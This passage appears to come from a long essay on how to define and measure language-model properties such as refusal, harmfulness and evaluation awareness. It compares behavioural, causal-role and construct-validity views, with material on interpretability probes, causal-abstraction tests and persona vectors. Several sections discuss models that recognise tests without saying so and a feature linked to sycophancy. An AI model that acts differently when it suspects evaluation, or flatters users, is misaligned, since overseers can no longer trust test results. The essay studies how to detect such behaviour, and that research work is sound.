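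In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a closely related view, interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, including how it would behave in other circumstances. The system needs no particular neuron for each belief, and it need not be conscious or intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an interpretationist can therefore credit language models with beliefs and intentions.

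*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies both views to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a way of acting. One such agent, in a simulated town, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A dispositionalist would ask whether the agent's dispositions, taken together, match those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. An interpretationist would ask whether treating the agent as such a being predicts its behaviour well. This case is unusual because a sentence in the agent's memory is an internal candidate for a belief, so a researcher can read the supposed belief directly and compare it with the agent's behaviour.

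Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They think that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, but that access to the models' internals is perfect. They therefore find it easier to argue for beliefs and desires from internal representations than on interpretationist grounds.

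### Block's machine

The classic objection to behavioural definitions is that the wrong kind of process can produce the right behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) raises this objection against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then describes a machine that meets the definition.

1. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour.
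2. They keep those in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person, "Aunt Bertha", would say.
3. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.

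The machine will respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply before the conversation began. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up each reply, rules intelligence out. He does not require intelligent systems to work the way people do, and would count Martians with a quite different psychology as intelligent.

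Nobody could build the machine, but a definition is supposed to hold for every possible case, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. An hour's typing at 40 words a minute comes to 2,400 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ sequences of that length, nearly all of them nonsense. A language model has far too few parameters to store the machine's table, so the example gives no reason to think that models merely look up their answers.

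A natural reply is that behaviour includes what a system would do in untested situations. This helps against a machine that passes one test by luck, but not against Block, because his table covers every conversation possible within the hour. He adds that programmers could in principle build a table for a test of any fixed length. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. If so, Block's example doesn't show that processing matters.

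Block's argument counts against a behavioural definition of evaluation awareness much more than against one of refusal or harmfulness. Suppose the programmers had filled the table with cruel and dangerous advice. The machine would be as harmful as a model that worked out the same advice for itself, and a company deciding whether to release it would have no reason to treat the two differently. Similarly, a machine that printed a refusal would have refused. But if the machine printed "I think this is a test" from its table, it would be odd to say that it had recognised anything. "Evil" is somewhere in between, since people use the word both for doing harm and for intending it.

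### What finite tests leave open

If the definition includes behaviour in untested situations, nobody can observe all the behaviour it covers, even where Block's objection has little force. Suppose a model gives 200 answers and a judge finds none of them evil. If the answers are independent and the true rate of evil answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. The result is still compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 evil answers in a million.

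Even this limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. Two models can answer every test question identically and still differ on a question that contains some unusual phrase. More test questions of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Ten answers to each of 20 questions are also weaker evidence than one answer to each of 200 questions, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

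A property can be a disposition even if nobody can be certain that a model has it. Salt is soluble even though nobody has dissolved every grain. But this uncertainty weakens the argument that behaviour is easy to check. Researchers can easily check what a model did in tests, but if "evil" means only that, a model that behaved well in them and would do terrible things elsewhere counts as harmless. A definition that includes everything the model would do is more plausible, but tests alone can't settle whether a model meets it. Internal evidence may help, since the network's weights largely determine how it will respond to untried inputs.

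### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers use a system's internal workings to help identify what it believes and wants. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which means they are attitudes towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a system that represents a war could believe the war has started or have war as a goal.

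His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

For Chalmers, a system's attitudes depend on its computational facts together with relevant facts about its environment. In a neural network, the computational facts include the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. To get from these facts to attitudes, he draws on two principles that recur in philosophical theories of mental content:

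- Information: a state represents something if it carries information about it, roughly by correlating with it under the right conditions.
- Use: a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

Probing relies mainly on the information an internal state carries, while steering and patching test how the model uses that state. Chalmers doubts that either information or use is enough by itself. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

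He partly agrees with the behavioural view. Outputs are among the facts he starts from, and he thinks that acting on one's beliefs to get what one wants is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. But he allows internal differences to matter even when behaviour is the same, so his starting facts could distinguish Block's machine from one that works out its answers.

A sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, produced a feature that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers remarks that sycophancy looks more like a behavioural disposition or character trait than a concept, since one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. He does not claim that a direction is a trait. The feature might indicate that the model has the goal of being sycophantic, but its activity alone doesn't establish this.

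The programme is also far from complete. Probes need examples that researchers already know to be true or false, and it is unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals. Even for beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) sets four conditions. An internal representation should be accurate where one would expect the model to be right, cohere with related representations, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does. The last condition makes behaviour part of the test, and Friedman and Duede object that a state of mere acceptance could meet all four.

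### Early and late readouts

Anyone who wants a readout to define a property also has to choose how far into the network to take it, and there is a problem at either end. After the last layer, a model gives each possible next token a score, which is the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector u for that token. These scores determine the probabilities. Leaving out a rescaling step, and assuming the standard way of sampling, the relative chance of starting an answer with "Sorry" or "Sure" is

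log [p(Sorry) / p(Sure)] = (u_Sorry − u_Sure)·h

The right-hand side is an unscaled projection onto the direction u_Sorry − u_Sure. It is an excellent readout of whether the model is about to refuse, but only because it restates the probabilities of the two openings. Someone who holds the behavioural view can therefore accept it without changing their position.

An earlier readout can tell researchers something new, but it can also disagree with the behaviour. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so for any direction v

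h_final·v = h_early·v + (later additions)·v

If the early projection is 4 and later layers contribute −6, the final projection is −2. A threshold of zero would then classify the early state as refusing and the final one as complying. Gemma 2-2B-it fabricated answers about invented things even though its activations already distinguished them from real ones, which shows that an early signal can fail to determine the output.

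An experiment that Chalmers discusses has both problems. Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that lead the model GPT-J to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The most important were in the last layer, at the final token, as expected, since the output comes directly from there. The next most important were in a middle layer. When researchers changed that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the behaviour that goes with the belief.

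The problem is less severe for traits that show over a whole answer. A readout taken at the end of the prompt, even from the last layer, comes before the answer, so it can predict text that does not exist yet, as Chen and colleagues' persona-vector readings did. If such a reading is high but the answer is harmless, the reading is a false alarm on the behavioural view, unless the model would behave badly in other situations. For Chalmers, it could still be a correct reading of something the model represents, depending on what information the state carries and how the rest of the network uses it.

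## The view that causal role defines the property

The causal role of a state is what brings it about and what it does to the rest of the system. On the causal-role view, a model has a property when one of its states plays the right role, whatever that state consists of. For refusal, the definition could be

the model is refusing ⇔ it is in some state that harmful requests normally bring about and that normally leads it to decline them

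This definition is looser than the direction view because it doesn't specify a layer or direction, but stricter than the behavioural view because something inside the model has to connect the request to the refusal. Block's lookup machine, for example, has no single state that is caused by signs of a test and then shapes its various replies, so someone who holds the causal-role view can deny that it recognises tests.

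### One role, many bases

Philosophers developed this view for minds and call it functionalism. A functionalist might define pain as the state that injury causes and that makes a person wince and want it to stop. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue against the theory that pain is one particular kind of brain state. That theory implies that an octopus, whose nervous system is very different from a human's, could not be in pain even if injury affected it the same way. Putnam thought it more likely that both have a state with the same role. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the point to the sciences in general. Money can consist of coins, shells or entries in a bank's records, and economists can state laws about it although these things have nothing interesting in common physically. One role can have many physical bases, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

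Multiple realizability is a difficulty for the direction view. Two networks that start training from different random weights generally end up with different internal coordinates, so a vector from one usually has no meaning in the other. A defender of the direction view can reply that each model has its own refusal direction, but something has to make both of them refusal directions, and the obvious candidate is that they play the same causal role.

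Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that kinds with very different bases may be useless to science. "Jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who measures the density of a thousand pieces of jadeite learns nothing about the density of nephrite. If the bases of pain in humans and octopuses differ as much as the two minerals do, experiments on human pain don't support conclusions about octopus pain either. Kim preferred to treat human pain and octopus pain as separate kinds. The equivalent for language models would be to study "refusal in Llama" and "refusal in Qwen" separately and give up on studying refusal in general. Kim's objection matters in practice because researchers mostly experiment on small open models and hope that the results carry over to others.

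Functionalists reply that some generalisations follow from the role itself. A thermostat may contain a bending strip of metal or a digital sensor. Either kind will overheat a house if hung in a cold draught, because a thermostat's role is to turn on the heating when it detects cold. Only the digital kind stops working when its battery runs out. By the same reasoning, "a harmful request that fails to trigger the refusal state will get an answer" should hold for any model with such a state, while "removing this vector stops the refusals" may hold for only one. The reply works as long as enough of the interesting generalisations follow from the role, and researchers have to find out case by case whether they do.

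### Testing a role with interchange interventions

Functionalists rarely had a way to check whether a brain state plays a given role. With a neural network, researchers can copy any internal state from one run into another and observe the effect. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for finding algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify a network's details. A test has four steps:

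1. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named variables.
2. For each variable, they choose a place in the network and a map τ from the activations there to the variable's values. Many activation states can map to the same value.
3. They pick two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the base, but with the activations at the chosen place copied from the source run. They do the same in the algorithm, running it on the base with the variable's value copied from the source.
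4. They check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

IIA = (number of base–source pairs with matching outputs) / (number of all pairs)

A small network that computes XOR shows how this works. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two input bits, a and b, is 1. The network has two hidden values, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

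| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm computes P = "a or b" and Q = "a and b", and answers 1 if P is true and Q is false. The map τ sets P to false when h₁ is 0 and to true when h₁ is 1 or 2, and it sets Q from h₂. Copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the network outputs 2, which counts as 1. The algorithm also answers 1, because P is true in the source and Q is false in the base. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 base-source pairs, whether h₁ or h₂ is copied, so the IIA is 1 for both variables.

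A rival hypothesis is that h₁ already stores the final answer, with 1 meaning yes and both 0 and 2 meaning no. This readout gives the right answer for every input. But in the interchange just described, this hypothesis predicts an output of 0, the source's answer, and the network outputs 1. The prediction matches the output for only 11 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.69. Interchange can therefore expose a readout that detects a property without playing that property's causal role.

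The rival description, in which the network computes XOR at once and passes the result on, gets a perfect score if we suppose that h₁ and h₂ together store the answer. Copying both gives the network the source's entire hidden layer, so it always outputs the source's answer, and the IIA is 1. The description in which the network computes "or" and "and" and then combines them also has a perfect score.

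### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such rivals are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They searched it in two ways, which correspond to the field's two main strategies.

The circuit-first strategy looks for a part of the network that can do the task alone, then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to label every neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A label counted only if it was consistent with τ, the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states. Running the network for a step and then applying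 τ had to give the same value as applying τ and then running the algorithm for a step. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The algorithm-first strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network where it has perfect IIA. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect mappings in total, after discarding those that duplicated a more general one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so perfect IIA was not enough to determine which one the network uses.

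Some of the surplus comes from the choice of boundary between "false" and "true". In a second XOR network of theirs, one neuron's activation falls as more inputs are switched on. The neuron computes "not both" if the boundary is at −0.003 and "neither" if it is at 0.321. The value h₁ in the example above has the same ambiguity, since a boundary at 0.5 makes it "or" and one at 1.5 makes it "and". An exhaustive search of the second network found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they could map 4 of the 56 XOR formulas they listed onto the network perfectly.

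As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no significant further change up to six.

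The implications for language models are unclear, because they are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks. A network with two binary inputs has only four different inputs (apart from the random noise added in training), so few interventions could rule an explanation out. Someone testing a language model can use thousands of prompts. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also only three neurons wide. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that anyone who expects this needs to show why.

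The counts also combine two kinds of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A functionalist can accept the same algorithm in different places, since multiple realizability allows one role to have many bases, even within one network. Different algorithms are a problem for the view because the tests then don't determine which roles the network's states play.

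### Maps that do the work themselves

So far, τ has computed variables from neurons, alone or in groups. Researchers who study language models usually use directions instead. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds these directions through training. It rotates the coordinates of a layer, copies some of the new coordinates from the source run, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible change of coordinates, however convoluted, not just a rotation.

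Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it, provided that

- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, as is true of text;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
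- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map does the computing. The layer still contains the whole input, so the map can compute the value of each variable in the algorithm and store it in its own coordinate. After the swap, the map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation. Some activation gives the right output, so the map can be built to return that one. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network does not have to use it.

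Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task that requires naming the right person. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The two smallest models never learn this task. With a flexible map, the researchers aligned an algorithm for the task perfectly with untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. When they allowed only rotations, the largest model's alignment improved during training roughly in step with its performance.

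Putnam had come to a similar conclusion about functionalism by 1988. He argued that if physical states can be paired with computational states in any way at all, even a rock runs every simple program. The usual response is to restrict which pairings count, and researchers can restrict maps in the same way. But each restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Researchers who let the map read only single neurons assume that neurons are the units that matter, while those who let it only rotate the activations assume that variables lie along directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis again. DAS finds only directions, so researchers can't use it to show that the causal-role view doesn't depend on them.

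Requiring the map to work on new cases restricts it without relying on directions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. This requirement is probably the best defence available for the causal-role view, since a state that plays a role should play it for Juana and for anyone else. But generalisation is a matter of degree, because the flexible maps did generalise to unseen sentences when the names were familiar. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear maps but cannot justify this formally.

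### One algorithm or two?

Even if two researchers agree on which maps to allow, they may disagree about whether two networks have the same mechanism. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 14, which is 2. Small networks that learn this task place each number a at a point on a circle,

E_a = (cos 2πa/n, sin 2πa/n)

where n is the size of the clock. For n = 12, the number 5 lies at 150° and 9 at 270°. (Networks generally use several such circles at once, each of which goes round at a different rate, or frequency.)

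As McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, researchers first found networks that add the angles. This algorithm, the Clock, has the internal state

h = (cos 2π(a+b)/n, sin 2π(a+b)/n)

In the example, 150° + 270° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues then showed in 2023 that other training settings lead to a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points:

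h = ½(E_a + E_b) = cos(π(a−b)/n) · (cos π(a+b)/n, sin π(a+b)/n)

The average of the points for 5 and 9 lies at 210°, half of 420°, so later layers have to double the angle. The pairs (5, 9), (6, 8) and (7, 7) all add up to 14, and in a Clock network they produce the same internal state. In a Pizza network, their states point the same way but have lengths of 0.5, 0.87 and 1, because the length depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues also found both algorithms in the same network.

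McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks, which appear to produce one behaviour by two mechanisms, use versions of one more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set, and the two sets have only one member in common. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do this approximately. Each neuron responds to one frequency and is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. With enough frequencies, only the correct answer is in all the sets. On this account, Clock and Pizza networks compute the activity of these neurons differently, but the neurons serve the same purpose in both.

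The abstract description also yields a prediction that holds for both. McCracken and colleagues show mathematically that, if neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. When they trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks on clocks of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew this way in all three. To answer Kim, functionalists need a generalisation like this one, which covers different bases and which researchers would miss if they studied each base separately. This kind of unification does not always succeed. An earlier proposal for a single algorithm covering both modular addition and the reordering of lists failed when researchers analysed networks trained on lists and found that they worked differently.

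Whether a Clock and a Pizza network have the same mechanism depends on the level of description. Someone can treat them as the same when asking how many frequencies a network will use, but not when asking what its attention block does, because the Pizza networks in these experiments had fixed, uniform attention and the Clock networks learned theirs. At a more abstract level, every network that gets the sums right "adds a and b", and so does a lookup table, which makes the causal-role view no different from the behavioural view at that level.

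The same choice comes up for the properties of language models. Suppose we define evaluation awareness as any state that is caused by signs of a test and changes the model's answers. Then a model that merely writes more tersely when it encounters multiple-choice questions is aware of being tested. A more demanding definition might also require that the state lead the model to say it is in a test when asked, and that it go away when the model learns that the situation is real. Fewer models would meet this definition, and people would have more reason to care about those that did. An interchange experiment can show which of these definitions a model meets, but it can't determine which one we should use.

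### Dormant pathways

An interchange intervention can also create the causal role it seems to reveal. The mixed direction in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues did this by combining a disconnected part, which doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't normally vary. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a version with two numbers. The source state differs from the base state by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second number, so copying the whole state has no effect. But copying only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, changes the state by (½, ½). This turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second, and the output moves by ½.

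Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the same kind of naming task that Sutter and colleagues later used. They used DAS to train one direction in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They mainly measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name. At 0% the preference is unchanged, at 100% it is eliminated on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

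| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

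Removing the disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself, eliminates most of the effect in the feed-forward block. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch in the feed-forward block opened a dormant pathway, and that the model really uses the direction in the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and make two objections. One is that the search failed, because 4.2% is far below the scores they often get, such as around 85% for a reasoning task in the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance against relying on that measure, because a model often spreads a signal over several components, and three components that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer. That point about measurement seems right, but it doesn't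 show that this block is one of those components, and the result of copying the whole block suggests that it isn't.

Wu and colleagues also object that good explanations can count as illusions. They base this on the toy network, where patching along h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, the correct output. When they remove the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output and patch along the rest, they get only 1.8, so the test classes the obviously correct direction as an illusion. However, they get this result only because they leave the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as is usual for a direction, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch gives the full 5. The mixed direction leads to the same remainder, so the test can't distinguish the two candidates on this network. This is because the toy network has only one output; the feed-forward block in GPT-2 has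 768, so the test can distinguish directions there.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues would see a confirmed dormant pathway as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure in the network, while Makelov and colleagues think a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the model does the task. The dispute was not bitter. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

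Tanyel and Ayvaz propose measuring a learned direction's excess, which is any effect it has beyond that of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. They tested DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models and found an excess at most of the places they examined. In one small model judging a film review, a learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximizing its own. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an excess, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

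These results matter less for persona vectors than for DAS. Under some simplifying assumptions, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that copying along a difference-of-means direction has about the same effect as copying the whole state, because nobody trained the direction to maximise anything. But they did not test steering, which can push activations further than any copied value.

On the causal-role view, whether a dormant pathway counts depends on the word "normally" in the definition of refusal. If a role is what a state does when the model runs on ordinary inputs, a dormant pathway has no role, and copying the whole state is the right check. The check could still fail if two parts of a layer both carry the signal and cancel each other out, because the whole layer would then seem to do nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible as a general explanation. If a role instead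 includes what a state could do under any circumstances, dormant pathways count. That is reasonable for someone worried about attacks on a model, but only if some input can activate such a pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz list whether any input can do so as an open question.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid all these problems is to stop asking for a unique explanation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the model, even if other explanations do so equally well. They interpret the reply by Wu and colleagues partly in this way, since people can use a DAS direction to predict what the model will do after an intervention, whatever the direction represents. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions,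 so physicists don't have to choose between them.

The pragmatic reply is sensible for many purposes. An engineer who wants fewer harmful answers can use any intervention that reliably reduces them, and doesn't have to care that quite different steering vectors can have nearly the same effect. The reply supports claims that a state detects or controls refusal, but it doesn't establish what the property is. If two incompatible accounts of the refusal state are equally useful, usefulness can't make one of them true.

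The comparison with physics also overstates how much rival explanations of a network agree. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every possible experiment, whereas rival explanations of a network often agree only on the experiments already done. Suppose that two separate circuits in a network each compute XOR when isolated, and two researchers disagree about which one the network uses. They should expect different results when someone removes one circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria of this kind, under which an explanation also has to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, since in their experiments it never left only one explanation.

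## The view that a readout is one fallible measure among several

Psychologists also face rival explanations that fit the same evidence. They can't observe anxiety directly, and no single sign of it, such as sweating or a worried answer on a questionnaire, appears in every anxious person and in nobody else. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a property a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show in people's test performance. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after. On the construct view, evil, refusal and test awareness in a language model are constructs in the same sense.

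### A property known through a network

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That is enough to predict sweating from X, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat at such news too. So they add that X correlates at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety, rather than ambition, explains this pattern.

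They call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network, and they say the construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. For evaluation awareness, the network might contain the same links as the more demanding causal-role definition given earlier, from signs of a test to what the model says when asked. But the construct view doesn't require a single internal state to fill that causal role, and it assumes that every measurement has its own errors.

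On this view, a judge's rating of behaviour has no special authority. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a test of "compulsive rigidity" that checks whether patients count the dots in a drawing. Suppose a patient doesn't count them but a psychiatrist rates the patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening blotters isn't obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. Similarly, if the projection on the evil vector is high but GPT-4.1-mini gives the answer a low score for evil, a researcher needs other evidence to decide which is wrong.

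Cronbach and Meehl also use the example of the thermometer, which helped answer the charge that persona vectors are circular, but their version sets a higher standard. Besides agreeing with people's sense of heat, thermometers had three kinds of support: different observers got the same readings, melting points turned out to be nearly constant, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. Persona vectors have some evidence of the first two kinds, but only sketches of an explanatory theory, such as Beckmann and Butlin's idea of a gateway direction.

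Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who claims to measure a construct has to set out the steps from the construct to observations, and can't maintain the claim if the predictions keep failing. This is their reply to a critic who might say that the view can't be refuted because a researcher can blame any bad result on the measure. A more serious worry is that the view explains how to find out whether a model has a property, but not what the property is. Cronbach and Meehl leave room for treating constructs either as real dimensions of people or as convenient summaries, and they admit that a construct's meaning stays partly open when few laws link it to observations and other constructs. The view is therefore compatible with the behavioural and causal-role views, but not with the claim that one readout defines the property.

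### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two checks on a measure. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less well with measures of other properties. For example, if the projection on a sycophancy vector correlates at 0.6 with a judge's ratings of sycophancy, that is evidence of convergent validity. But if it also correlates at 0.6 with the judge's ratings of friendliness, it lacks discriminant validity, and the vector may only measure a warm tone.

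Campbell and Fiske also warn that every score reflects the measurement method as well as the trait. They re-examined a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy. Two persona vectors built by the same recipe could likewise give similar readings because they share a method. Agreement between two very similar methods, such as two vectors built from different halves of one set of questions, shows only that a measure is reliable.

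In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran both checks on supposed states of language models. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models, with each probe based on a difference of means between two opposite instructions. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 on each state, and left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation.

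Convergence was weak. The rating and the probe reading from before the question had a clear positive relation in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. The relation was stronger when the probes were read after the question, but discrimination was still weak. A rating was most closely related to its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give about eight, though a finer comparison found that ratings were slightly more closely related to their own probes than to the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the wellbeing probe.

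The error is more likely to be in the ratings than in the probes, which passed two separate tests. Steering the model along the probe directions changed the tone of its answers as expected, and telling it to sound happy or bored changed the probe readings. But asking for a rating also shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last answer. Asking a model about its state may therefore change the state that the researcher is trying to measure.

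Comparing whole models is harder because there are few of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared its own questionnaire with a standard personality test across 25 models. The largest correlation between the two was 0.53, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Measures can also agree for an uninteresting reason. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when standard methods from psychology are used to extract a general ability from many benchmark scores, the result is largely a stand-in for the model's size.

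### Thirty-six directions for one property

Evaluation awareness is a good test case because researchers have used readouts of it to compare models of different sizes. They want these readouts partly to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They usually take a difference of means between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Matching removes some irrelevant differences within each pair, but the researcher still has to choose the wording that suggests a test.

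Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of framing changes a probe direction. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, giving 36 pairs. Every pair used the same task text, so only the framings could make the resulting directions differ.

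To score a direction, Noël followed earlier studies and used 400 new prompts, some labelled as tests and some as real use. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score is the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Noël computed this score for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The three examples below use the same evaluation framing, a notice that human supervisors are monitoring a trial, and differ only in the framing for ordinary use.

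| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
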